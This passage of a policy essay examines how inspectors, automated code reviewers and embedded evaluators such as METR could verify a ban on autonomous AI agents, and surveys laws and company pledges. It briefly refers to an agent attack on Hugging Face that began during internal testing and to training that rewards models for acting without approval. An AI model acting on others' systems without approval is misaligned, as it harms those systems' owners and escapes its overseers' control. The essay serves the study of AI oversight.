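Inspectors could compare the chips the company has bought and rented with those in its declared data centres. If the totals did not match, they might ask for a search warrant. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used this power.

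### Would inspection reveal too much?

Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on AI to fail because inspectors would need more access than governments would allow. They suggest regulating behaviour instead. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to make a similar argument. It warns that access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a site, as they would at a coding-assistant company.

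Verification researchers answer that a machine could do the inspection and report only violations. A review of the company's training code is a good test of both positions. Suppose the code contains a legal, cheaper way to train models that no competitor knows, and an illegal set of tasks that reward a model for working all day without approval.

A human inspector would have to read a lot of code to find the tasks and might well see the training method too. Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect, so an inspector could remember one. Pfizer had a similar fear when Russian experts visited its plants. Vaynman and Volpe's objection would be very strong if the inspector worked for a rival government.

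An automated reviewer could report the tasks without mentioning the training method, but it would make mistakes. If staff made 10,000 changes to the code each week and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, someone would have to examine about 100 innocent changes a week, or 5,200 a year. This would disclose far less than letting an inspector read everything, but the flagged changes could still include valuable secrets.

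Courts already manage this kind of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues report that in patent cases in northern California, the other side's reviewers read a company's source code on the company's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The reviewers cannot take copies, and someone logs every inspection. Inspectors could examine flagged code under similar conditions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, and note that AI companies' own employees can often move to one directly.

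The inspectors would still have to establish that the company had run the code the reviewer read. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares ways to prove what an AI service ran. Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Secure areas inside chips are faster, but the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Some methods that take less computation give only statistical assurance.

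Even perfect secrecy would not help the reviewer determine what the tasks were for, and an inspector who received only a finding of "possible violation" would still have to decide whether the company had broken the law. A precise law would help more than a better reviewer. For example, it could forbid any training that rewards a model for completing a task without recorded approvals.

Automated review therefore answers much of the objection about secrets, but it does little to solve the problem that lawful and unlawful work look alike. It is more promising within one country, where a regulator can compel access and punish an inspector who leaks. Between rival states, each side would also have to trust the reviewing model and the computers it ran on. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is better founded for agreements between states, which were their subject.

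Regulating how agents behave would avoid some of these problems. A law could forbid agents from acting on other people's systems without approval, and the owners of those systems might notice violations. But under such a law, the company could still build the agent and use it internally, which the assumed law bans. The attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing, so a rule that applied only once an agent affected outsiders might apply too late.

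METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the public report, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence. Outside evaluators can therefore see valuable secrets without publishing them, but everyone else has to take their word for much of what they found. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access did not settle every question even for the evaluators.

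### What developers and governments have offered

By December 2026, several laws required AI companies to disclose risks or accept audits, but none provided for inspections to look for banned research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they are complying with the law. Such an auditor could check whether a company had followed its published safety plan, but the plan need not forbid autonomous agents.

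Developers have gone further voluntarily. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work under the company's new arrangement.

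On 30 November, Amodei proposed making such access part of federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements legislation should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully improving itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". The embedded evaluators he proposes would check how a company builds powerful AI, not whether it has obeyed a ban on agents.

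Evaluators could still practise some of the skills an inspector would need. Anthropic says that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). To check this, an evaluator would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the model and what those jobs were for. An inspector looking for a hidden agent would need much the same records.

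Critics doubt that evaluators chosen by a company can restrain it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company could withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote before METR's autumn assessment, which showed that METR would openly report how much Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic still decided what to remove, and a government inspector could not accept that arrangement when checking for a crime.

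OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

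Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right for companies to remove sensitive information. The most serious unresolved findings would eventually go to a government body. They also mention that a contract could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to join a voluntary scheme, but it would be useless for enforcing a ban. Voluntary schemes also expose only the companies that take part to embarrassment and lawsuits.

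*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the White House could resist it.
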